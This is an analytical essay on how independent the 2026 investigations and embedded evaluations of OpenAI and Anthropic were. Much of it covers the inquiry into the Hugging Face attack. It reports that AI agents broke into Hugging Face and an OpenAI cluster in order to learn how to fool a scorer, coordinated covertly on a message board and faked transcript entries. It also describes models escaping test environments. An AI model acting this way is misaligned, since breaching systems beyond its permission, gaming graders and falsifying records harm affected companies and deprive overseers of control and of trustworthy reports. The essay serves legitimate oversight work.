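Irregular, the contractor that built the test environments Anthropic's models got out of, is in the most awkward position. If it investigated the break-ins, it would have to divide the blame between the test set-up and the models. Irregular would look better if the models were at fault, because it built the set-up. But it would also have a reason not to upset Anthropic, its client, whose own first account put most of the blame on the set-up. There is no reason to expect these opposing interests to cancel out.

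The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on developers for its budget, but it had the same problem in August, when it investigated the incident in its own tests. Another team could check its count of out-of-scope actions against the logs. But even with public funding, the institute isn't a neutral judge of whether it should have allowed internet access or whether its staff noticed the incident quickly enough, because both questions are about its own judgment.

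METR has a milder version of this problem. On June 26, 2026, it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later it reported on the Hugging Face attack, in which only a minority of the agents ran on that model, so METR was not mainly judging its own work. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had done something the evaluation should have predicted, METR would have had to report its own mistake.

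The overlap is likely to grow. METR has spent weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. When an agent eventually gets past one of those systems, METR will be among the best-qualified investigators, partly because it has tested the system. It will also have to ask whether its own testing missed the weakness that the agent used.

Excluding everyone with prior involvement would remove much of the available expertise. It would be better to treat the evaluator as a witness, who hands over configuration files, network logs and correspondence and explains how the test worked. People who had no part in the test would judge whether its design was at fault. The evaluator could still help interpret what the model did.

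Findings that an evaluator makes against itself need less independent checking. ExploitGym reports that 30–40% of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. That admission embarrassed its creators, which is a good reason to believe they weren't trying to minimise the problem. If they had reported 2%, someone else would have needed to check the figure.

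## Who controls the evidence and the report

An investigator who takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission for almost everything else. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a good test of how much that permission matters, because METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI and published the terms they worked under.

The attack took a few days. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, using login details that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI, they copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

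### The agreed scope

OpenAI itself decided that there would be an outside inquiry. It reached an agreement with METR on July 29, eight days after admitting its agents' part in the attack and one day after METR published its general proposal for such investigations. The Decoder reported that METR's two central questions were what motives lay behind the misbehaviour and where those motives came from. The agreement covered the first question but left out most of the second.

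The agreement covered seven questions. Six were about the agents and resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, about the benchmark. The agreement ruled out everything else, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and how well OpenAI had responded. The team also had no mandate to find out whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face.

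OpenAI said it chose June 26 because an agent first gained administrator access to the package store that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR's transcripts support the July 13 date, but METR could not check the June 26 date.

These limits are sensible for an inquiry into one attack, but they exclude a lot. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. They also continued after July 13, targeting OpenAI itself, and by July 19 they had administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI writes that its staff then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows what else happened in that period, since METR could not investigate it and OpenAI wrote little about it.

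Even within the agreed dates, the team had almost nothing from the first ten days. The only transcript it saw from before July 6 was one it had requested, in which an agent comes across a message board that other agents are already using. OpenAI assured the team that it was not missing any critical steps from this period, and that a fresh installation of the package store on July 6 had wiped the earlier messages. The team could therefore describe how agents cooperated in the attack, but not how they first learned to cooperate.

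This affected one of the in-scope questions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on a message board. METR could not pursue this. OpenAI's own report is more informative than METR's on this point, and less flattering to OpenAI. It states that the main model's training was meant to improve collaboration, among other things, and that training had in rare cases rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Someone who reads only METR's report could easily think that the teamwork emerged spontaneously.

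### Three visits

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Records | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | No confident conclusions, partly because the full set of entries arrived late on the last day |
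| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | The team traced messages to their authors and found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier ones | The team reconstructed the agents' main projects and discovered that some transcripts contained faked entries |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Put back together, they came to just over 70,000 messages and files.

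If METR had published after the first or second visit, readers would not have learned about the faked entries, which are probably the most important finding about the evidence itself.

OpenAI's way of choosing the transcripts also mattered. For the first two visits, its staff had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a good way to find agents that attacked, but it gives a poor idea of how many did not. For the third visit, they searched for the name of the message board, much as METR had proposed. This picked up agents that had used the board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

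METR discovered the gap by taking 100 random messages and trying to find who wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the team traced only three of them (20%) to their authors. With so few messages, the true share could be between about 4% and 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to roughly 20–30%, or slightly more, since the search probably missed some matches. So OpenAI's own staff confirmed that the team had been working with less than a third of the relevant activity.

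The team had no right to demand more data, but it could tell readers what was missing. On August 3 it proposed wider datasets to OpenAI, but said it was happy to continue without them as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without them because collecting them would take substantially longer. On August 7 the team submitted a draft in which it warned that its transcripts contained only a minority of the activity. Five days later OpenAI invited the team back to see a much fuller set.

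OpenAI may have just needed the extra time, but publishing a report with that warning in it would have been awkward, and that prospect may have helped more than any appeal to good practice. An investigator who can't compel evidence should therefore at least insist on the right to describe what she did not get.

During the third visit, the team repeated its check and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and a likely author for nearly all of the rest. This is strong evidence that the transcripts cover the message board well, but weaker evidence that they cover the whole attack, because an agent that only read the board would leave no message to sample. Some agents also shared files in other places. METR believes these other channels carried a small minority of the communication, but it relied partly on an OpenAI estimate that it had not checked carefully.

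The investigators could not take the data with them. When they left after the first visit, OpenAI sent their unfinished draft and some supporting material to the investigators' own accounts, and they did much of the writing elsewhere. Several footnotes record details they could no longer check. For instance, one agent seemed to agree to sacrifice its task for the good of the group, but METR could not confirm that it did so.

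### Reasoning without experiments

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since cut off access to, so the team could not test its ideas about why the agents took part and had to rely on their written reasoning. In July, Anthropic based its first account of its own models' break-ins on the same kind of evidence, then withdrew that account after its researchers ran experiments.

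An investigator could fairly easily design a test of METR's explanation that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The investigator could restart agents from shortly before the attack, truthfully tell half of them that nothing would check their transcripts for cheating, and count how many in each group still attacked. If the numbers were similar, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

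The team had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the other 5% of the agents. But a rerun would also have needed the test environment, which OpenAI had shut down for good reason. Building a safe copy, with a fake Hugging Face to attack, was hardly possible in six days.

### AI systems as the investigators' tools

Because of the same time limit, three people handed most of their reading to AI agents. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, one person at 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read all 1,300.

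OpenAI controlled how fast the team's AI agents could work. It set a limit of 40 million tokens a minute during the first visit, then raised it to 180 million and later to 400 million. At 5 million tokens per transcript, one pass through them all would take nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. The team made 12 such passes over the final dataset. OpenAI also had to switch off safety filters that had at first interfered with the work. The team's access to evidence therefore depended on the free credits as much as on the transcripts.

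In each pass, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, and rated every example from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output of some passes, including the one on how agents organised themselves into teams.

METR reports, for example, that one AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the faked entries. A later search specifically for them found at least 96 transcripts with fakes but missed the fakes by the agent that had founded the message board. The 7% figure is therefore a minimum. If the search missed one affected transcript in three, the true figure would be about 11%.

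Because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to side with the agent it was reading about, METR worries that its report may be too charitable about the agents' deception. METR also thinks the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The first error would make readers less alarmed and the second would make them more alarmed, so they can't correct for both by assuming that things were worse than METR reports.

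Carelessness is enough to explain every error METR describes, and there is much better evidence for it than for the more disturbing possibility that the analysts lied. Still, agents running on the same model had knowingly joined in the attack, and METR suggests that reading about agents helping one another might have made an analyst more inclined to do the same. METR noticed no lies but is not confident that it would have. Platformer found this among the most worrying parts of the report.

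The same precautions would help against both. A model from a different developer could reread a random sample of the transcripts, and the investigators could plant some transcripts with known faults to see how many the analysts caught. METR mentions using only OpenAI's models. OpenAI would understandably refuse to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run another developer's freely downloadable model on its own machines.

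### Records the agents may have altered

METR also had to consider whether the agents had already tampered with the evidence. Its reasons for thinking they had not done so on a large scale are fairly convincing for the period up to July 13. All the fakes it found were obvious tests. Setting one up left traces in the transcript, so an agent could not easily hide this. If any agents had moved from small tests to erasing all signs of their tampering, METR would expect to have found some attempts in between.

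It is a bit less certain that the messages on the message board are intact. The team saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. However, OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20, when agents already had administrator control of the cluster it ran on. They could have changed messages from the week of the attack, and the transcripts that would show this were outside the agreed dates. METR thinks it unlikely that they made important changes, since they had little reason to. That seems right, but METR inferred it from the agents' motives and had no transcripts from the days when tampering was easiest.

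### OpenAI's control over the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry. OpenAI had the right to redact anything else that was not already public. To limit the damage from this right, METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

When OpenAI cut something important, it and METR tried to agree on a sentence telling readers what kind of information was missing. If they had failed to agree, METR would have had to disclose in the statement at the top that there was an important cut, but could not have said what it was. OpenAI therefore could not quietly remove a key finding unless METR was willing to sign a misleading statement.

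The statement covers only what METR judged important to its conclusions. OpenAI cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. That context might be very important to a researcher studying where the behaviour came from, yet make no difference to METR's answers to the seven agreed questions. The statement also cannot cover records that the team never saw.

Some redactions make METR's reasoning impossible to check. The machines that agents ran on sometimes restarted, which erased part of the transcript. METR first calculated that these restarts had erased the record of 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board, then decided that this was too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change. The lower figure is probably about right, because it agrees with METR's check of 100 messages.

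OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version for the company had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased many of the others. The limit matters a lot for questions about what an agent knew or intended, because the exact words are the evidence. The agents wrote in clipped, strange language that even the investigators sometimes could not interpret. In one case the investigators were so unsure of the meaning that they left out even a paraphrase, to avoid suggesting false precision. Without the limit, they could have printed the passage and let readers judge.

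Readers cannot see the other changes. OpenAI commented on at least four drafts between August 2 and August 24. In response, the team corrected mistakes but also edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Careful investigators show a draft to the people it describes, who can spot errors. But readers of the finished text can't tell whether METR softened a sentence because it was unfair or because OpenAI disliked it.

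METR admits that it worried about future invitations, which gave it a reason to soften its report. It explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it does not want to punish a company for sharing information voluntarily, but it stands by its substantive claims.

If we take METR at its word, the effect was on what it emphasised, how it phrased things and perhaps what it left out. The report's praise for OpenAI is an obvious place to look. METR thanks OpenAI's staff, calls the company very forthcoming and says the exercise sets an "excellent precedent", a phrase it repeated to the press. The praise may be entirely deserved, but because METR admits to worrying about future invitations, readers will wonder whether it would have been as generous to a company it did not expect to investigate again.

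The team submitted at least six versions of its report to OpenAI. As a practical remedy, a third party bound to secrecy could compare them and publish a short account of which findings became milder and whether new evidence justified the changes.

### What the inquiry added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and it differs from METR's on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat "by finding the solutions online". According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers about two days before they got into Hugging Face's systems, and were mostly looking for information about the scorer.

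Some evidence supports OpenAI's version. METR had its AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. By their labels, 97 agents showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, so the timing is better evidence than the percentages.

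The difference affects what needs fixing. If agents break into other companies to steal answers, a developer can reduce the incentive by storing the answers more securely. That would not stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool whoever checks their work. METR's report also led Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, to correct its earlier claim to readers that the agents wanted the answer key.

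The two reports also seem to contradict each other about tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR believed the transcripts OpenAI had given it were the real record, and it found faked entries in them. Perhaps OpenAI meant different logs, or meant that no fake had ever fooled a grader. Neither report discusses the discrepancy.

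The arrangement made an unresolved question like this likely. On August 19, a week before publication, OpenAI received a draft that included the finding about faked entries. METR did not see OpenAI's report until it came out, and checking OpenAI's claims was out of scope. If they had exchanged drafts, they could have settled the question or at least explained their disagreement.

METR filled some other gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. METR does not print them either, but reports that they clearly limited an agent to one specified weakness for breaking into its target and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. This makes it harder to argue that the agents misunderstood the task. METR also searched all its transcripts for agents that thought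 about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

On the questions outside METR's scope, the public has only OpenAI's account. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. One of OpenAI's charts of how misbehaviour grew during training covers "some part of training" for one of the runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI may have had a good reason to choose that part, but nobody outside the company can examine the rest.

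### Was it independent?

Critics in the online discussion of the report objected to more than OpenAI's power to make cuts to it. One thought the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI would not let it examine how the agents began cooperating. The most serious charge was that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny.

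The best defence is that OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which developers normally guard closely. It also confirmed METR's complaint about missing data when it could have disputed it. The additional transcripts led to an embarrassing discovery, and OpenAI let METR publish it. A company that only wanted a flattering report would probably have stopped after the first visit.

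Withdrawing would also have left the public with only OpenAI's report, including its less accurate account of the motive and its reassuring sentence about the logs. Withdrawing would make sense if a developer's terms prevented the investigators from saying what they had not been allowed to see. Here they were free to say it, and they did so at length.

Still, the critics are right about the word "independent". OpenAI controlled the investigation's start, scope and evidence, as well as the final cuts to the report, and METR mentions no right to check later whether the promised fixes work. The team was free to choose its methods and draw its own conclusions. OpenAI seems to have used its powers with restraint, but the arrangement depends on that restraint and wouldn't protect anyone if OpenAI behaved badly.

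### Which findings the terms weaken

The basic facts of the attack are well supported. Hugging Face had its own logs and a strong reason to correct OpenAI, and it published a detailed technical account in July. METR relied on both companies for technical details of the break-in. It could check the message board by matching messages from one source with actions from another. Someone would have had to alter both consistently to create a false picture.

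The findings that embarrass OpenAI also deserve more trust than the rest, because OpenAI's power over the text and METR's worry about future access both pushed towards a milder report. That pressure is unlikely to have produced a harsh finding. The faked transcripts are the clearest example of such a finding. Another is the estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack, although it came from AI analysts and could be off by a fair amount.

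By the same logic, readers should be more careful with findings that OpenAI would welcome. One such finding, that the benchmark contributed to the attack, is well supported because OpenAI's own figures link the message board to tasks that no model has ever solved. But the terms prevented METR from saying how much the benchmark mattered compared with training or weak safeguards, so the finding can't be used to divide the blame among them.

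The terms most weaken findings that something did not happen. If the AI analysts missed half of the agents that thought about alerting a human, the true number would be between six and twelve, still less than 1% of the transcripts, and the conclusion would hold. But METR also reports that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, and that it saw no agent succeed in editing the record of its past actions. A few missed transcripts could overturn either finding. METR's analysts were inclined to excuse the agents they read about, had already overlooked faked entries, and had no transcripts from the week after July 13, when the agents had the most power to hide what they had done.

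## Evaluators admitted by the developer's consent

The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave the data behind. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. These embedded evaluators have access to some internal systems and staff, and can study a model while the developer is still training it.

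Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by querying the model. And a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Most of this work is evaluation, since it doesn't begin with a failure. It would still help after a failure, because an evaluator who already has access knows what records exist and what normal behaviour looks like. But she has access only because the developer agreed, and developers sometimes refuse. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British state institute for testing.

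### The agreements of 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very robust. Events at OpenAI that summer fit this conclusion fairly well.

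The companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication. However, each could leave the project at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not have told anyone. Such unannounced departures could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 companies have a serious weakness, and half of those 40 leave when they learn that METR has found it. Then 20 of the remaining 80 have the weakness, which is 25% instead of 40%. Nothing suggests that any company left METR's project, but readers would not know if one had.

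The next agreement was more restrictive. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR states that it did not change its conclusions or tone. OpenAI also approved the embarrassing finding that METR had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

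The timing of that post is a good argument for deeper access. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, and partly credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use. When METR published the post on June 26, OpenAI's agents had already been leaving one another messages for weeks. METR had tested the model remotely and otherwise relied on what OpenAI told it, so it could not have seen the messages. It did write that nobody could confirm whether models were learning to evade monitoring without deep access to internal systems.

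In September, METR agreed to investigate the break-ins by Anthropic's models. It does not appear to have published a report on them by early December.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR now had "employee-like access". Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish.

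OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
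- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares four of the year's arrangements. The evaluator was METR in the first three and Transluce in the last.

| | Four-company report, May | GPT-5.6 Sol review, June | Work at Anthropic, from August | Pilot at OpenAI, from December |
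| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Best internal models, with raw reasoning, and company information | Remote use of the model, with raw reasoning, and some answers from OpenAI | Internal data and about 15 interviews, then employee-like access | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Scope | Risk of rogue deployments | Mainly the model's capabilities | How far AI speeds up research, then wider risks | OpenAI's own tests of alignment |
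| Duration | One month | Before release | Eleven weeks for the first report | Six weeks |
| Pay | No fee | No fee | No fee, but free tokens | No fee, but free computing |
| Redaction | Non-public information | Non-public information | Non-public information | Non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
| Veto or delay | Neither; companies got a week's notice | OpenAI had to approve the post | No veto under the October terms | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
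| Disclosing limits | Evaluator could flag important redactions | Evaluator described OpenAI's power to block | Evaluator could disclose redactions and their effect | Evaluator can also list refused requests |
| Power to stop | Any company could leave silently | OpenAI could block publication | Anthropic can withdraw access | OpenAI decides on any further access |

OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such a delay is reasonable if the problem is a security hole. METR and Redwood Research, for example, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in its monitoring of agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).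 A delay for repairs should end on a fixed date, or it can turn into a veto, and somebody needs to check the repairs.

### The right to say what is missing

An evaluator who has to keep evidence secret can at least tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of one's work "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential.

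This right matters because readers can draw conclusions from a refusal only if they hear about it. While METR was working at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question.

Suppose a reader had thought it 50% likely that the figures would embarrass Anthropic. Suppose also that a company would drop such a check half the time if the figures were embarrassing, and 20% of the time if they were not, perhaps to keep them from rivals. After learning that Anthropic dropped the check, the reader should raise the probability to

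0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 71%.

The percentages are made up, and someone who thinks companies routinely protect this kind of information would raise the estimate much less. But if METR had been forbidden to mention the check, readers would have had no evidence to judge by.

Transluce has one of the more useful versions of this right. It will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A list of refused requests covers evidence the evaluator never saw, which a statement about redactions does not. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

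Even with a right to disclose limits, an evaluator may not tell readers about every omission. The evaluator usually decides which omissions are important enough to mention, as in the Hugging Face inquiry. For the May report, companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims. METR did not disclose each removal because it didn't consider the details highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admits was subjective. Sometimes an evaluator also cannot describe a redaction clearly without revealing what was removed.

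Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. If Transluce found a similar problem during its pilot, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings. It could tell the public only that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions.

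### A report without most of its best evidence

METR's November report on Anthropic is the best example so far of what deep access can produce and how much of the result the public gets to see. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people between August 12 and October 29.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. After Anthropic's cuts, METR could still publish a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

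Readers can check how far the remaining evidence supports the main conclusion. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The public evidence therefore shows that progress has probably sped up, but someone with only these numbers might well estimate a speedup of 1.5 times instead of 2.

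For the rest, readers have to trust METR. The redactions did not deprive METR of any evidence, since it saw everything on the list before Anthropic made the cuts. But honesty isn't enough to make its conclusion reliable, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate of about two to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so at least one of them presumably had doubts. Readers can't tell whether those doubts were justified. The 80% figure is even harder to assess, because separating AI's contribution from everything else depends heavily on how the company works internally.

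Evidence that would help a rival can support either conclusion, so the missing evidence isn't necessarily more alarming than the published part.

The access did produce one finding that no outsider could have made. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had the private version of the same report, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but it would have left readers with a lower number and much less sense of how uncertain it was.

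Some people with a public duty to examine the matter have not been able to see the evidence either. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the business and technology committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11.

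Byrne has the better argument, because members of parliament do not build AI models. The strongest reason for refusing is that a committee might leak the report, and Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members read it in a secure room.

Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence confidential, but investors accept a short opinion from them because accounting has detailed public standards, so readers know roughly what an auditor had to check. AI has no comparable standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too early. Companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to verify, and the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Until it does, readers who get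 a conclusion without its evidence mostly learn what a few well-informed people believe. That is worth knowing, but other researchers can't use it to improve the methods.

### Talking to the developer's staff

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many researchers thought the November pilots fell well short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also writes in its own announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

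Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

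OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This would help an evaluator who already knows whom to ask, but would do much less for an employee who has noticed something worrying and doesn't want her managers to know she is talking about it.

Even when Apollo talks to staff, it can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can independently establish it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. The rule is there for a good reason, since employees can be wrong and casual remarks are poor evidence. But it would have weakened the Hugging Face report, in which METR passed on an OpenAI researcher's unconfirmed remark about training and teamwork. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could have kept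 the remark out by declining to confirm it, though readers would have learned that it had declined to confirm something.

Employees also have reason to be careful with evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR, and the researchers dispute this. Any company may enforce its confidentiality rules, and outsiders can't judge from the competing accounts whether OpenAI did so fairly. Either way, an employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less to an evaluator, even about things she is free to discuss.

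Before starting work, an evaluator who relies on staff as witnesses could reduce this problem by agreeing with the developer on a written list of subjects that any employee may discuss with her. She could also ask that someone outside the employee's chain of command decide whether a disclosure broke the rules. Neither step would remove the fear entirely, since a manager could still find another reason to dismiss the employee.

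### Friends, staffing and revocable access

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Gyges' most serious objection concerns social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to step aside, and that METR probably would too if it followed the same rules.

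This concern has some merit, since familiarity is one of the five threats in the accountants' code. But researchers on frontier AI are a small group, many of whom have worked together, and a rule that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave few people who could understand the evidence. It seems more practical for METR to publish how many members of each team have close ties to the developer, and to keep those people away from findings about their friends' work.

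METR did something like this for the team member who had been discussing a job at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed in its November report that this person had received and declined an offer, and that a colleague without the same conflict had reviewed the work.

The best evidence of influence comes from METR's own admissions, which concern working relationships more than friendships. In the May report, METR writes that its need for good relations with companies affected the project's design, including the option to leave silently, and which redactions METR challenged. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend because readers can't tell from the report which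 of the four companies has the worst safeguards.

METR has, however, criticised Anthropic in public. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one, explaining the differences. This shows that METR will contradict Anthropic and that Anthropic will sometimes change its mind. Neither had much to lose, though, since METR did not dispute that the risk was low. A better test would be a finding that forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model.

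Gyges also points out that METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This is a strong objection to the idea that METR could watch everything Anthropic does. For example, if METR's six embedded staff each followed the work of ten people, they would cover 60 of Anthropic's employees. The objection is weaker against a narrow investigation, as the three-person team at OpenAI showed.

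The last objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which nobody disputes. METR repeats in the November report that it worries about future access, which would be an unusual worry for a supervisor. Anthropic writes that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. But METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's hardware, offices and tokens, so on an ordinary reading it doesn't fully meet that standard.

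### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Large American banks have teams of government examiners who work in their offices all year, but these examiners and their agencies have legal powers that METR lacks at Anthropic. The examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records and can question its officers under oath. If they find something seriously wrong, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives.

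Gyges calls the comparison a "malicious lie". That goes too far, because Amodei may only have meant that outsiders can work inside a company without paralysing it. Gyges also exaggerates examiners' powers by writing that they send bankers to prison, which takes a prosecutor and a court. But the main point is correct, since a bank can't opt out of supervision.

However, legal powers are not enough to make examiners tough. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks, feared speaking up and watered down their findings to reach consensus. Supervisors can also undergo "capture", which means they come to serve the interests of the firms they supervise.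 One person Beim interviewed had seen this set in within three weeks of starting the job. METR's first assessment at Anthropic lasted longer than that, at eleven weeks.

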